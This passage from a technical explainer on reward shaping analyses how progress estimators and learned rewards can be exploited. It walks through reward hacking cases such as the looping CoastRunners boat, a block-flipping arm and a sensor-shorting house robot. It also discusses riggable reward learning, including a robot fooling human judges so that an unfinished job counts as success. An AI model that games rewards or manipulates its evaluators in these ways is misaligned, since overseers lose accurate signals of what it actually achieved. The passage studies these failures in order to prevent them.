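An episode also ends when it reaches a time limit. If the limit stops the robot halfway to the sink, that state has zero potential in that episode but keeps its normal potential in episodes that continue past it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make zero potential in terminal states part of their definition of a potential function. *Event2Reward* applies the same rule when it turns a robot's predicted progress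 into reward.

### Why other formulas are riskier

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy.

To see why, suppose that every way of continuing from a state s earned the same discounted total of added reward, C(s). The reward for the next step plus the discounted total after it would then have to equal C(s), so

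F = C(s) − γC(s′).

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −C. So if F does not have this form, then from some state, two ways of continuing earn different totals of added reward. It is then easy to construct a task in which the continuation with less added reward is better, but by less than that difference, so the agent chooses the worse one. A simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards its goal, with no penalty for riding away, rode in circles for this reason.

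In a particular environment, other formulas can be harmless. Doubling the task's own reward, for instance, doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a new reward R′ to keep the same best actions in every state. There must be a function Ψ such that

E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality only for the actions that were already best. Ψ is the value function under the new reward, so the condition requires the original best actions to achieve that value and all others to fall short. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless rewards that are not potential-based.

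However, a designer can check Skalse and colleagues' condition only by knowing which actions are best, which is what the agent is training to find out. Similarly, Grześ points out that a designer who uses the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would have to adjust it to the environment's transition probabilities to be sure of preserving the best policy. Potential-based shaping requires neither kind of knowledge.

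### Paying for the level of progress

A level reward can make it better not to finish even when the estimate is perfectly accurate. Suppose progress rises by 0.1 per step and the episode ends when it reaches 1. An agent that finishes in ten steps earns

0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5.

An agent that stops at 0.9 and stays there until step 100 earns 4.5 on the way up and 91 × 0.9 = 81.9 while it waits, for a total of 86.4. A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 80.9 for the agent to earn more by finishing than by waiting, and it would have to grow by 0.9 for every step added to the time limit.

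The table compares these two behaviours under other formulas. It leaves out the task's own reward, and γ = 1 means no discounting.

| Payment | Finish at step 10 | Stay at 0.9 until step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level, γ = 1 | 5.5 | 86.4 |
| Level, γ = 0.99 | 5.2 | 53.5 |
| Change, γ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Change, γ = 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Discounted change, γ = 0.99, zero potential at the end | 0 | 0 |

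Under a level reward, discounting reduces the advantage of waiting, but a large advantage remains. Under a difference reward, finishing is better than waiting, but only by about 0.1.

The zeros in the last row show a drawback of the theorem's guarantee. Potential-based shaping gives every behaviour the same total, so the agent has no incentive to finish. The task's own reward has to provide that incentive, because an agent trained on shaping alone would have no basis for preferring one policy to another.

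Many robots have no automatic success signal, so *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for training robot arms, adds a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The estimator then defines the goal that the theorem leaves unchanged. If the estimator gives 0.95 to a state where the task is unfinished, training rewards reaching that state as if the task were complete.

### Is the plain change in progress a trap?

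Paying the plain change in progress avoids the need for a separate success signal, since finishing raises the estimate. But Tan and colleagues argue that it creates a "semantic trap" when training discounts later rewards. They start from the return of an episode that lasts T steps:

G = Σ γᵗ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to T − 1.

Each intermediate estimate Φ(sₜ) appears twice. The agent receives γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) on arrival and gives back γᵗΦ(sₜ) on departure, so it keeps (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ). It gives back the starting estimate without having received it, and it receives the final estimate without giving it back. Altogether,

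G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T),

where the sum now runs from t = 1 to T − 1.

Tan and colleagues then let T go to infinity, which makes the final term vanish. The remaining terms are the constant −Φ(s₀) and a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. They conclude that the agent will reach a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task.

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), which trains robots using a model's predictions of how many steps remain, splits the reward for a single step in the same way:

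Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)Φ(s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, so only the small level reward (1 − γ)Φ(s′) can affect the best policy. The paper calls this part the "core reward" and describes it as useful because it draws the robot towards states where the policy that produced the training data tends to do well.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent will stall. The final term vanishes only if the episode never ends, and finishing the task ends the episode. For an agent that finishes in ten steps with γ = 0.99, the final term is 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 times the final estimate, which is most of its return.

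Take a robot at Φ = 0.99 that can either finish on the next step or wait forever. Leaving out −Φ(s₀), which is the same in both cases, waiting is worth

(1 − γ) × 0.99 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.99.

If the robot finishes, T equals 1, so the sum is empty and the final term is worth 1.00. Finishing is therefore the better choice. In general, the final term is worth exactly as much as staying at the final estimate forever, so the robot loses no reward by ending the episode. Under a true level reward, the same robot would get 99 for waiting and 1 for finishing.

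However, an advantage of 0.01 is small, and Tan and colleagues' worry about risk is better founded. Suppose that an attempt to finish succeeds with probability p and otherwise breaks something, leaving progress at 0.5 for good. The expected gain from trying is

0.01p − 0.49(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 98%. With an end-of-task reward alone, any chance of success would be worth taking, because waiting earns nothing.

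Temporary setbacks can also make stalling the better choice. If a robot has to pull out a jammed plug before it can insert it properly, its progress might fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and reach 1 only k steps later. The return is then −0.09 + 0.10 × 0.99ᵏ, which is positive for k up to 10 and negative from 11 onwards.

When finishing is quick and certain, stalling is worth more than finishing only if the estimator scores the finished state below the nearly finished one. This could happen if the gripper hides the cup from the camera just after releasing it. If the estimate drops to 0.97, finishing is worth 0.97 and waiting 0.99. Tan and colleagues report that robots trained without potential-based shaping did stall in nearly finished states. The formula alone doesn't explain this, but there is so little to gain from finishing that small errors in the estimate could be enough to cause stalling.

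### Why the guarantee can fail to help in practice

The theorem describes the best policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. A bad potential makes the agent more likely to miss it because, by Wiewiora's result, using one is equivalent to starting with bad value estimates.

Even with a perfect potential, how quickly an agent learns can depend on its initial Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential Φ. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent soon found a good route. When they started at −1 or 1, it failed to settle on one within 100,000 steps.

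The reason lies in the first update. If all Q-values start at q₀, the first try of an action raises its value only if

r + F > (1 − γ)q₀.

For shaping to guide early exploration, all actions that make progress, and no others, should pass this test. Whether that happens depends on the task's ordinary step reward r and q₀, as well as Φ.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant c to Φ in every state where the episode continues. This lowers the reward for each step between those states by (1 − γ)c, so the designer can choose c to cancel the effects of r and q₀. In grid worlds with a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values with several shifts. For each starting value, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift.

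The shift can also backfire. In another version of the task, each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95. If Q-values start at 0, the right shift is −20, since this adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step. But the potential must still be zero where an episode stops, so the agent gets a large bonus when an episode ends, even if it ends because of the 250-step time limit. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Training runs with this shift either succeeded very quickly or never succeeded.

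This is consistent with the theorem, because every episode still gets the same total from shaping, wherever it stops. With unlimited training, the agent would learn that the bonus is available everywhere, but its early estimates don't reflect this, so the first ending it finds looks unusually good.

The size of the potential matters for a similar reason. Multiplying Φ by a weight β never changes the best policy, provided the potential is zero at the end. But with β = 2, the cup robot's last step earns 1 − 2 × 14/15 = −0.87, so its first successful delivery looks like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko conclude that reaching the goal looks attractive early on only if the potential stays below a limit set by the goal's reward and the starting values.

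On long tasks, potential-based shaping can also give a negative reward for real progress. This happens when the increase in Φ is smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. Suppose a robot needs 500 steps and each one raises Φ by 0.002. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.00198 − 0.01Φ(s), which is negative once the task is about 20% complete. Standing still earns even less, so the best policy doesn't change, but a learner whose value estimates start at zero receives a penalty on most steps of the correct route.

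Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using an exponential such as 32 to the power Φ as the potential. With γ = 0.99, any increase of more than about 0.003 in the original Φ then earns a positive reward, however far the task has advanced. The robot in the 500-step example makes slightly less progress than that per step, so the exponential would need a larger base.

Neural networks make these effects harder to predict. Potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of policies, including those that a network can represent. But the network has to learn values that include −Φ(s), which is difficult if the estimator gives very different scores to similar images. Training on one state also changes the network's values for others, so a state may no longer have its starting value when the agent first reaches it. If the estimator changes during training, the best policy stays the same, but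 shaping is no longer equivalent to changing the starting values.

Müller and Kudenko found that the shift still mattered with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and each step has a penalty of 1. With the car's speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the tested shifts, and the better one cancelled the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, shifts in the same direction made the agent fail almost immediately. These shifts add a bonus for ending the episode, and a Cart Pole episode usually ends because the pole falls.

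Preserving the best policy can also make an extra reward less helpful. Forbes and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without an incentive to explore. Their baseline agent got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They compared it with agents using three methods that keep such bonuses from changing the best policy. These methods either subtract the bonuses later in the episode or fade them out during training. None of these agents did better than the baseline.

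Forbes and colleagues' method adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best, and they report that it beat the baseline. The method uses the agent's learned estimates of value to decide when to adjust, so in practice its guarantee that the best actions stay the same is only as reliable as those estimates. The bonuses in this experiment rewarded novelty, so the result is only indirect evidence about progress rewards.

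## What happens when progress estimates contradict each other?

The circling bicycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. According to a passage Klassen quotes from the paper, the agent in the first experiments rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

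A bicycle riding in a circle with a 20-metre radius gets up to 40 metres closer to a distant goal, then moves the same distance away. The agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap. The reward was inconsistent because it counted net progress on a path that returned to its start.

### Pacing in a corridor

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and has 100 steps. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching cell 5, which ends the episode, and 1 for every step towards the goal. The table gives its undiscounted total reward when steps back carry no penalty, as with the bicycle, and when they carry a penalty of 1.

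| Behaviour | Steps back cost nothing | Steps back cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 15 | 15 |
| Pace to and fro for 100 steps | 50 | 0 |
| Pace for 94 steps, then walk to the goal | 62 | 15 |

Pacing earns 50 because half of the steps go forward. If the goal were worth more than 45, walking straight there would earn more than pacing for the whole episode. But pacing first and reaching the goal on step 99 would earn even more, however large the goal reward, because the agent would collect that reward as well as the reward for pacing.

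When each step back earns a reward of -1, it cancels the reward of 1 for a step forward. The progress rewards then add up to 5 on any route to the goal and to 0 on any route that ends where it began.

Strong enough discounting also discourages pacing. If steps back carry no penalty and γ is 0.99, the discounted return is 31.9 for pacing and 14.5 for walking straight. With γ = 0.95, it is 10.2 for pacing and 12.7 for walking straight.

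A penalty for every step may not help either. In Klassen's example, each step has a penalty of 1, each step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back therefore earn a net reward of 1. With no time limit and no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

### The boat that never finished

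OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for advancing around it, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

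Hitting a target is a reasonable sign of progress the first time. Once the target reappears, the boat can earn the same points again without getting any farther. The reappearance undoes the apparent progress, but the player loses no points for it, just as a step back in the corridor goes unpenalized.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explains the loop, but making the points potential-based would not have been enough to fix it. OpenAI used the game's score as the task's reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The fix would also have required a reward for finishing, which potential-based shaping doesn't provide.

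### When do comparisons contradict each other?

The same problem can arise with models that estimate progress by comparing an image from before an action with one from after it. Suppose a robot has to put a cup away, and finishing the task earns 1.0 in total. The model gives +0.3 when the robot reaches for the cup, +0.3 when it lifts the cup, and −0.4 when it puts the cup back and withdraws its arm. The robot is back where it started, but it has earned 0.2. Ten rounds of this earn twice as much as finishing the task.

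Each score looks sensible by itself because the two steps forward are positive and the step back is negative, so checking only the signs would not reveal the mismatch. In a long episode, even a much smaller mismatch can add up to a large reward. If moving a cup forward gives a reward of 0.10 and moving it back gives −0.09, then 300 steps of moving it back and forth give a total of 1.5. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the total from this loop to about 0.55, but it also reduces the value of finishing a long task.

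There is an exact condition that rules out such profits. Call the comparisons free of contradiction if all routes between the same two states have the same undiscounted total, and assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The comparisons are then free of contradiction exactly when they add up to zero around every loop. In that case there is a single potential Φ such that

d(a, b) = Φ(b) − Φ(a).

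The proof starts with comparisons that don't contradict each other, meaning that their total depends only on the start and end states. A loop starts and ends in the same state, as does staying still, which earns nothing. The loop must therefore also add up to zero.

Now suppose instead that every loop adds up to zero. Take two routes from a to b, with totals P and Q, and any route from b back to a, with total B. Each of the first two routes forms a loop with the route back, so

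P + B = 0 and Q + B = 0.

Hence P = Q, and the comparisons are free of contradiction.

We can construct the potential by picking any state, setting its Φ to 0, and defining Φ(a) as the total of d along a route from that state to a. All such routes have the same total, so the choice doesn't matter. Adding the move from a to b to a route to a gives a route to b, so Φ(b) = Φ(a) + d(a, b). Conversely, differences in a potential always sum to zero around any loop.

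A comparison model without contradictions is therefore equivalent to a progress score for each state. Its comparisons have the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so the policy-invariance theorem applies if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

Some moves are irreversible. A robot that smashes the cup can't go back, so no loop passes through that state. But two routes to it can still have different totals, and the agent will prefer the higher one. A model that compares any two images can also score moves that the robot cannot make, so an engineer can test it on loops that never occur in practice. With all pairs available, it is enough to check that

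d(a, b) + d(b, a) = 0 and d(a, b) + d(b, c) + d(c, a) = 0

for all pairs and triples of states, because longer loops can be cut into triangles.

Checking only that each move and its reverse cancel out would miss some contradictions. Suppose that moving from A to B scores 0.2, B to C scores 0.2 and C to A scores −0.3, and that each reverse move gets the opposite score. Every move cancels with its reverse, but an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A earns 0.1 each time.

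An estimator can pass all these tests and still be wrong. The cup robot's reversed potential, which was highest when the most work remained, would pass them.

Designers can also build a model that cannot contradict itself. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, which of two images is closer to the goal. They then train a separate network to give each image a single score r, so that the predicted probability of preferring image A to image B is

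exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The vision-language model might rank image A above B, B above C and C above A. If these three answers are equally common, the best fit gives all three images the same score, which removes the contradiction but gives the agent no guidance about them. More generally, wrong answers now produce errors in a potential, which may slow learning but cannot let the agent gain net reward by going around a loop.

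### When the score depends on history

An estimator that also uses earlier frames can detect whether a robot with an empty gripper has already delivered the cup, but it then gives the same view different scores depending on those frames.

This needn't be a contradiction if the score belongs to the history instead of the view. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, extend potential-based shaping in this way. Let h be the list of states visited so far and h′ the same list with the next state added. The shaping reward is

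F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

The terms cancel as they do for single states.

Okudo and Yamada wanted to use subgoals that people had suggested, such as points on the way through a set of rooms. An obvious potential is one that is high at a subgoal and zero elsewhere. The trouble is that the agent gets a reward for reaching the subgoal and loses it on leaving, even if it leaves in the right direction. Their potential instead counts the subgoals reached so far:

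Φ(h) = η × (number of subgoals reached),

where η is a constant. The agent keeps its credit after moving on, and going back to the same subgoal adds nothing. They report that agents learned faster with this potential than with a standard algorithm or other ways of using subgoals, in two navigation tasks and a robotic picking task. A similar count would have given the CoastRunners boat credit for each target only once.

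The guarantee applies to comparisons between actions that follow the same history. If the agent sees only the current view, it can't tell whether it is reaching a subgoal for the first time or the second, so the same move seems to earn different rewards at random. Including the count in what the agent observes avoids this. For agents that cannot observe the full state, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues) attaches the potential to the agent's belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, which summarise what it has seen and done.

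A running score also limits how much an agent can gain from contradictions. If the reward at each step is the change in Φ(h) and the scores lie between 0 and 1, the undiscounted total cannot exceed 1, however erratic the scores are. Rewards from separate comparisons at each step have no such limit, which is why the cup-lifting robot could keep earning 0.2 per round.

### Random errors and repeatable errors

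An estimator can also contradict itself because its readings are noisy. Suppose the cup robot's estimator reports the true progress plus a new random error at each reading, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The program needs two scores to calculate a difference reward, one from before each step and one from after it.

If the program stores each reading and uses it for both steps it belongs to, the intermediate errors cancel along with the scores. After 100 steps, only the first and last errors remain, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the program takes two new readings at every step, none of the errors cancel and the standard deviation is 0.71.

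In both cases the errors average to zero, so the added variance slows learning without favouring any particular behaviour. Mataric's claim that robots can learn despite noisy progress estimates is most plausible for this kind of error.

Even random noise can be exploited, though, if the reward treats gains and losses differently. Suppose the designer rewards every apparent gain and ignores every apparent loss. A robot that stands still then collects an average of 0.028 per step, because half of the errors look like progress. Over 100 steps it collects 2.8, while a robot that delivers the cup in 15 steps collects only about 1.1. The bicycle's reward had the same flaw, although the bicycle had to move to exploit it.

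Errors tied to particular states do not average out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* assumes that each state has a fixed rule for turning the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Each time the robot returns to the shower, it gets the same false reading. Because the agent learns about a state's reward only by being there, nothing it observes elsewhere can correct the error. The paper treats the boat race the same way, since circling always gave a high observed reward although the boat made no progress along the track.

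A trained neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same score, so its errors repeat. If the network scores single states and the reward is the undiscounted difference between successive scores, these errors bias the scores, but the rewards around any loop still sum to zero. If it compares pairs of states instead, the errors can make the total reward around some loop positive, and the agent can collect that reward on every lap.

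### Several estimators at once

Robots often have more than one progress estimator. If the reward from each estimator is the change in its own potential, the total reward is the change in Φ₁ + Φ₂, which is also a potential. The estimators may favor opposite actions and give the robot little guidance, but the robot can't accumulate reward from them by repeating a loop.

That protection can disappear when estimators switch on and off. Mataric used two estimators, and the one for avoiding other robots was active only while another robot was close. Suppose every reward and penalty has size 1, the other robot stands on the route home, and the avoidance estimator is active during a step only if that robot is close when the step begins.

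A robot carrying a puck earns +1 from the homing estimator for taking one step towards home, which brings another robot within range. It gets no penalty for moving closer to that robot because the avoidance rule was inactive when the step began. The robot then steps back, getting −1 for moving away from home and +1 for moving away from the other robot. It is now back where it started, with a total reward of +1 for the two steps.

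Changing the size of the avoidance reward changes the robot's net gain from the loop but doesn't remove it. If the rule checks the distance at the end of each step instead, the robot loses 1 on the same loop and has a reason to keep out of range even when its way home passes the other robot. A potential-based reward would avoid both problems because the robot would lose as much for coming into range as it gains for leaving.

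### An estimator that changes during training

Engineers may retrain an estimator while the agent is learning, so that it can judge situations that the agent has only just reached. The new scores then differ from the old ones. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this does not change the best policy if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

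where t is the time when the agent entered s and t′ the time when it entered s′.

The formula deducts the potential that the agent received for entering a state, even if the state's potential has changed since. Suppose the agent gets 0.6 for entering a state, and an update then lowers that state's potential to 0.4. Deducting 0.4 on the next step would leave the agent with 0.2 for no progress. If the original 0.6 is deducted instead, all the potentials cancel except −Φ(s₀, t₀), which the agent's later actions can't affect.

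Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one version, every state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the current distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents with either kind of shaping still learned the 41-step route, although they took longer than agents without shaping. This is a counterexample to Laud's argument that a potential must settle before the agent can.

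With several agents, shaping of this kind doesn't change the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents could settle for a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, for 10 if they succeeded and −10 if they failed. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they did so more often. The potentials contained no useful information about the game, but they happened to change how the agents explored in a way that helped them coordinate.

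Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential throughout learning and rely on this theorem. Their agent also learns from a store of past experience, which contains shaping rewards calculated with earlier versions of the potential. After each update to the potential, they recalculate all of these rewards, so that both scores in each difference come from the same version.

### When the agent can influence its future reward

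Devlin and Kudenko's theorem assumes that the task's own reward stays fixed while the shaping changes. It doesn't apply if the agent is still learning what the task's reward should be, because that reward does not cancel out. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

In their setting, a complete history h of actions and observations determines a probability P(R | h) for each possible reward function R. The average reward function after that history is

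e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R.

The learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*, meaning the agent can push the result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and being a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

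Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever reward function applies.

| Choice | Value if "banker" is right | Value if "doctor" is right | What the child gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more under either reward function. The child still asks the mother because her answer puts it in the first column, while the father's would put it in the second. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a blog post on the same problem, calls this choosing a strictly dominated policy.

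A riggable process can also give an agent a reason not to learn. Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid world and trained agents with Q-learning. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asked, its reward was the average of the two reward functions. The agent therefore avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. This earned it 4.9 under the averaged reward, but −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

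The problem disappears if both parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking then reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on such facts about the environment. They also show how a counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write the reward itself. If its reward is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing so.

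With this protection, designers probably can't keep correcting the reward while the agent learns. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the agent could influence the corrections. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers usually assume an agent's actions can't affect its task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but not in the real world.

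The risk depends on what the progress estimator controls. If it only supplies potential-based shaping, the agent gains nothing in total by influencing later scores. But if the estimator also decides when the task is complete, updating it changes the goal. For example, if engineers retrain the estimator on people's judgements of a robot's latest attempts, a robot that makes an unfinished job look finished can change what the next version accepts as success.

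Whether an agent has an incentive to do this on purpose depends on how it learns. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested that the agent should choose actions by its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only after seeing the result. Such an agent ignores how its actions affect future updates. The reply was that the current estimate already depends on the agent's earlier actions.

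In the grid world, a parent's answer changed the reward within the same episode, so the Q-learning agent could learn to seek some answers and avoid others. If engineers retrain a progress estimator only between episodes, an agent that maximises its return within each episode has no such incentive. Its behaviour can still drift in the same direction. If a few attempts happen to fool the people judging them, the next version of the estimator gives similar attempts higher scores, and further training makes them more common.

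## What happens when the estimator is wrong about progress?

An estimator whose scores are consistent with each other can still give a high score to an unfinished task. Depending on how the designer uses the score, the same error can lead the agent to pursue that high score as its goal or only slow its learning.

### One error, three uses

Suppose the cup robot can end an episode in two ways. In the true finish, it puts the cup in the sink, but the gripper partly hides the cup from the camera, so the estimator outputs 0.80. In the false finish, it holds the cup outside the sink, but the cup looks as if it is inside from the camera's angle, so the estimator outputs 0.95. The task's own reward is 1 for the true finish and 0 for the false one. The table shows the total reward for each, assuming no discounting and a starting estimate of 0.

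| Use of the estimate | True finish | False finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in progress replaces the task's reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Potential-based shaping, with zero potential at the end | 1 | 0 |
| Change in progress added with weight β, final score kept | 1 + 0.80β | 0.95β |

When the change in progress is the only reward, the rewards over an episode sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Errors at intermediate states cancel, so the robot earns the most reward by ending the episode in the state with the highest score, which here is the false finish.

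With potential-based shaping, the true finish would be better than the false finish by 1 even if the estimator gave the false finish a score of 95.

In the third row, the false finish earns more reward when 0.95β is greater than 1 + 0.80β, which happens once β exceeds 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the two scores were 0.50 apart, any β above 2 would be enough.

The first use is especially risky when the agent can reach many final states. Suppose that 1,000 unfinished states all have a true progress of 0.9, and that the estimator's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 1.06 on average, which is above the correct score of 1.0 for a finished job. With only ten such states, it would be about 0.98. An estimator can therefore have a small average error and still give its highest score to an unfinished job.

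An agent can learn to reach a false finish instead of the real one even when both score the same, if the false one is easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which put the underside on top. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping raises the underside to the same height as stacking does, so the arm had nothing to gain from stacking, which is harder.

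An agent that sees only the estimator's scores can't discover such a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves this by pairing every possible world with one where the agent observes the same rewards but the true rewards are reversed, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If the errors can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. The cup robot can do better in the second and third rows because the task's own reward gives it independent information.

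### Rewarding the means

Many estimators learn from people's judgements, and people who watch part of a task usually care about where it is heading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that such judgements mix *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, with *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function learned from these judgements then rewards the agent for achieving instrumental goals as well as terminal ones.

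In their terms, the true reward r(s) is what a state is worth in itself, and the value V*(s) includes what should follow from it. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − κ)r + κV*,

where κ, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states and could describe a robot that clears dirty cups indefinitely. In the first state, the robot waits for a dirty cup, which arrives with probability ε at each step. In the second, it holds the cup and receives a reward of −1 per step. In the third, it puts the cup in the sink, receives a reward of M, and returns to waiting. The robot can deliver a cup as soon as it has one or keep holding it. It aims to maximize its average reward per step.

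If ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a delivery takes 17 steps on average, of which 15 are spent waiting, and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. Holding a cup forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

| State | True reward r | Value V* (waiting = 0) | Learned reward with κ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a cup | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Delivering it | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

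Holding a cup has a high value because the long wait is over and a delivery can follow. But the learned reward gives the robot some of that value at every step, whether or not it delivers. With κ = 0.2, the robot earns 2.6 per step by holding the cup forever and 1.3 per step by delivering cups, so it never delivers.

In this case, any κ above about 0.13 has the same effect. With ε = 1/100 and M = 1,000, a κ of about 0.011 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed κ, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the best policy under the learned reward earns −1 per step.

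### How a learner comes to confuse them

The mixture can come from a standard way of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Suppose that two one-step clips start in the same state and end in s₁ and s₂. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose by the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

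σ(V*(s₁) − V*(s₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The learning method, however, assumes that people consider only the rewards within the clips. It therefore fits

σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂)).

With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the two can match only if r̂ equals V* plus a constant. This is complete conflation (κ = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, it produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.08, which is almost every case where delivering a cup is worthwhile. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of r and V* from them.

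*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) describes the general problem that inferring a reward from people's behaviour requires a model of how their behaviour relates to what they want, and no realistic model is completely right. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. Even if it does, the three-state example shows that a small error in the reward can lead to the worst possible policy.

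### How much depends on the example?

The result requires a goal that the agent can reach only occasionally and an intermediate state where it can stay indefinitely. If a new cup were always waiting (ε = 1), a robot with M = 20 would deliver cups even under complete conflation, because delivering would earn 6.67 per step and holding a cup would earn 6.33.

The outcome also depends on how much weight the agent gives distant rewards. Marklund and colleagues use the long-run average reward, which weights every step equally. If the robot instead maximises a discounted return under the learned rewards in the table, it delivers cups when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but keeps holding a cup when γ is 0.99.

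The theorem covers only this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work. They also say a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

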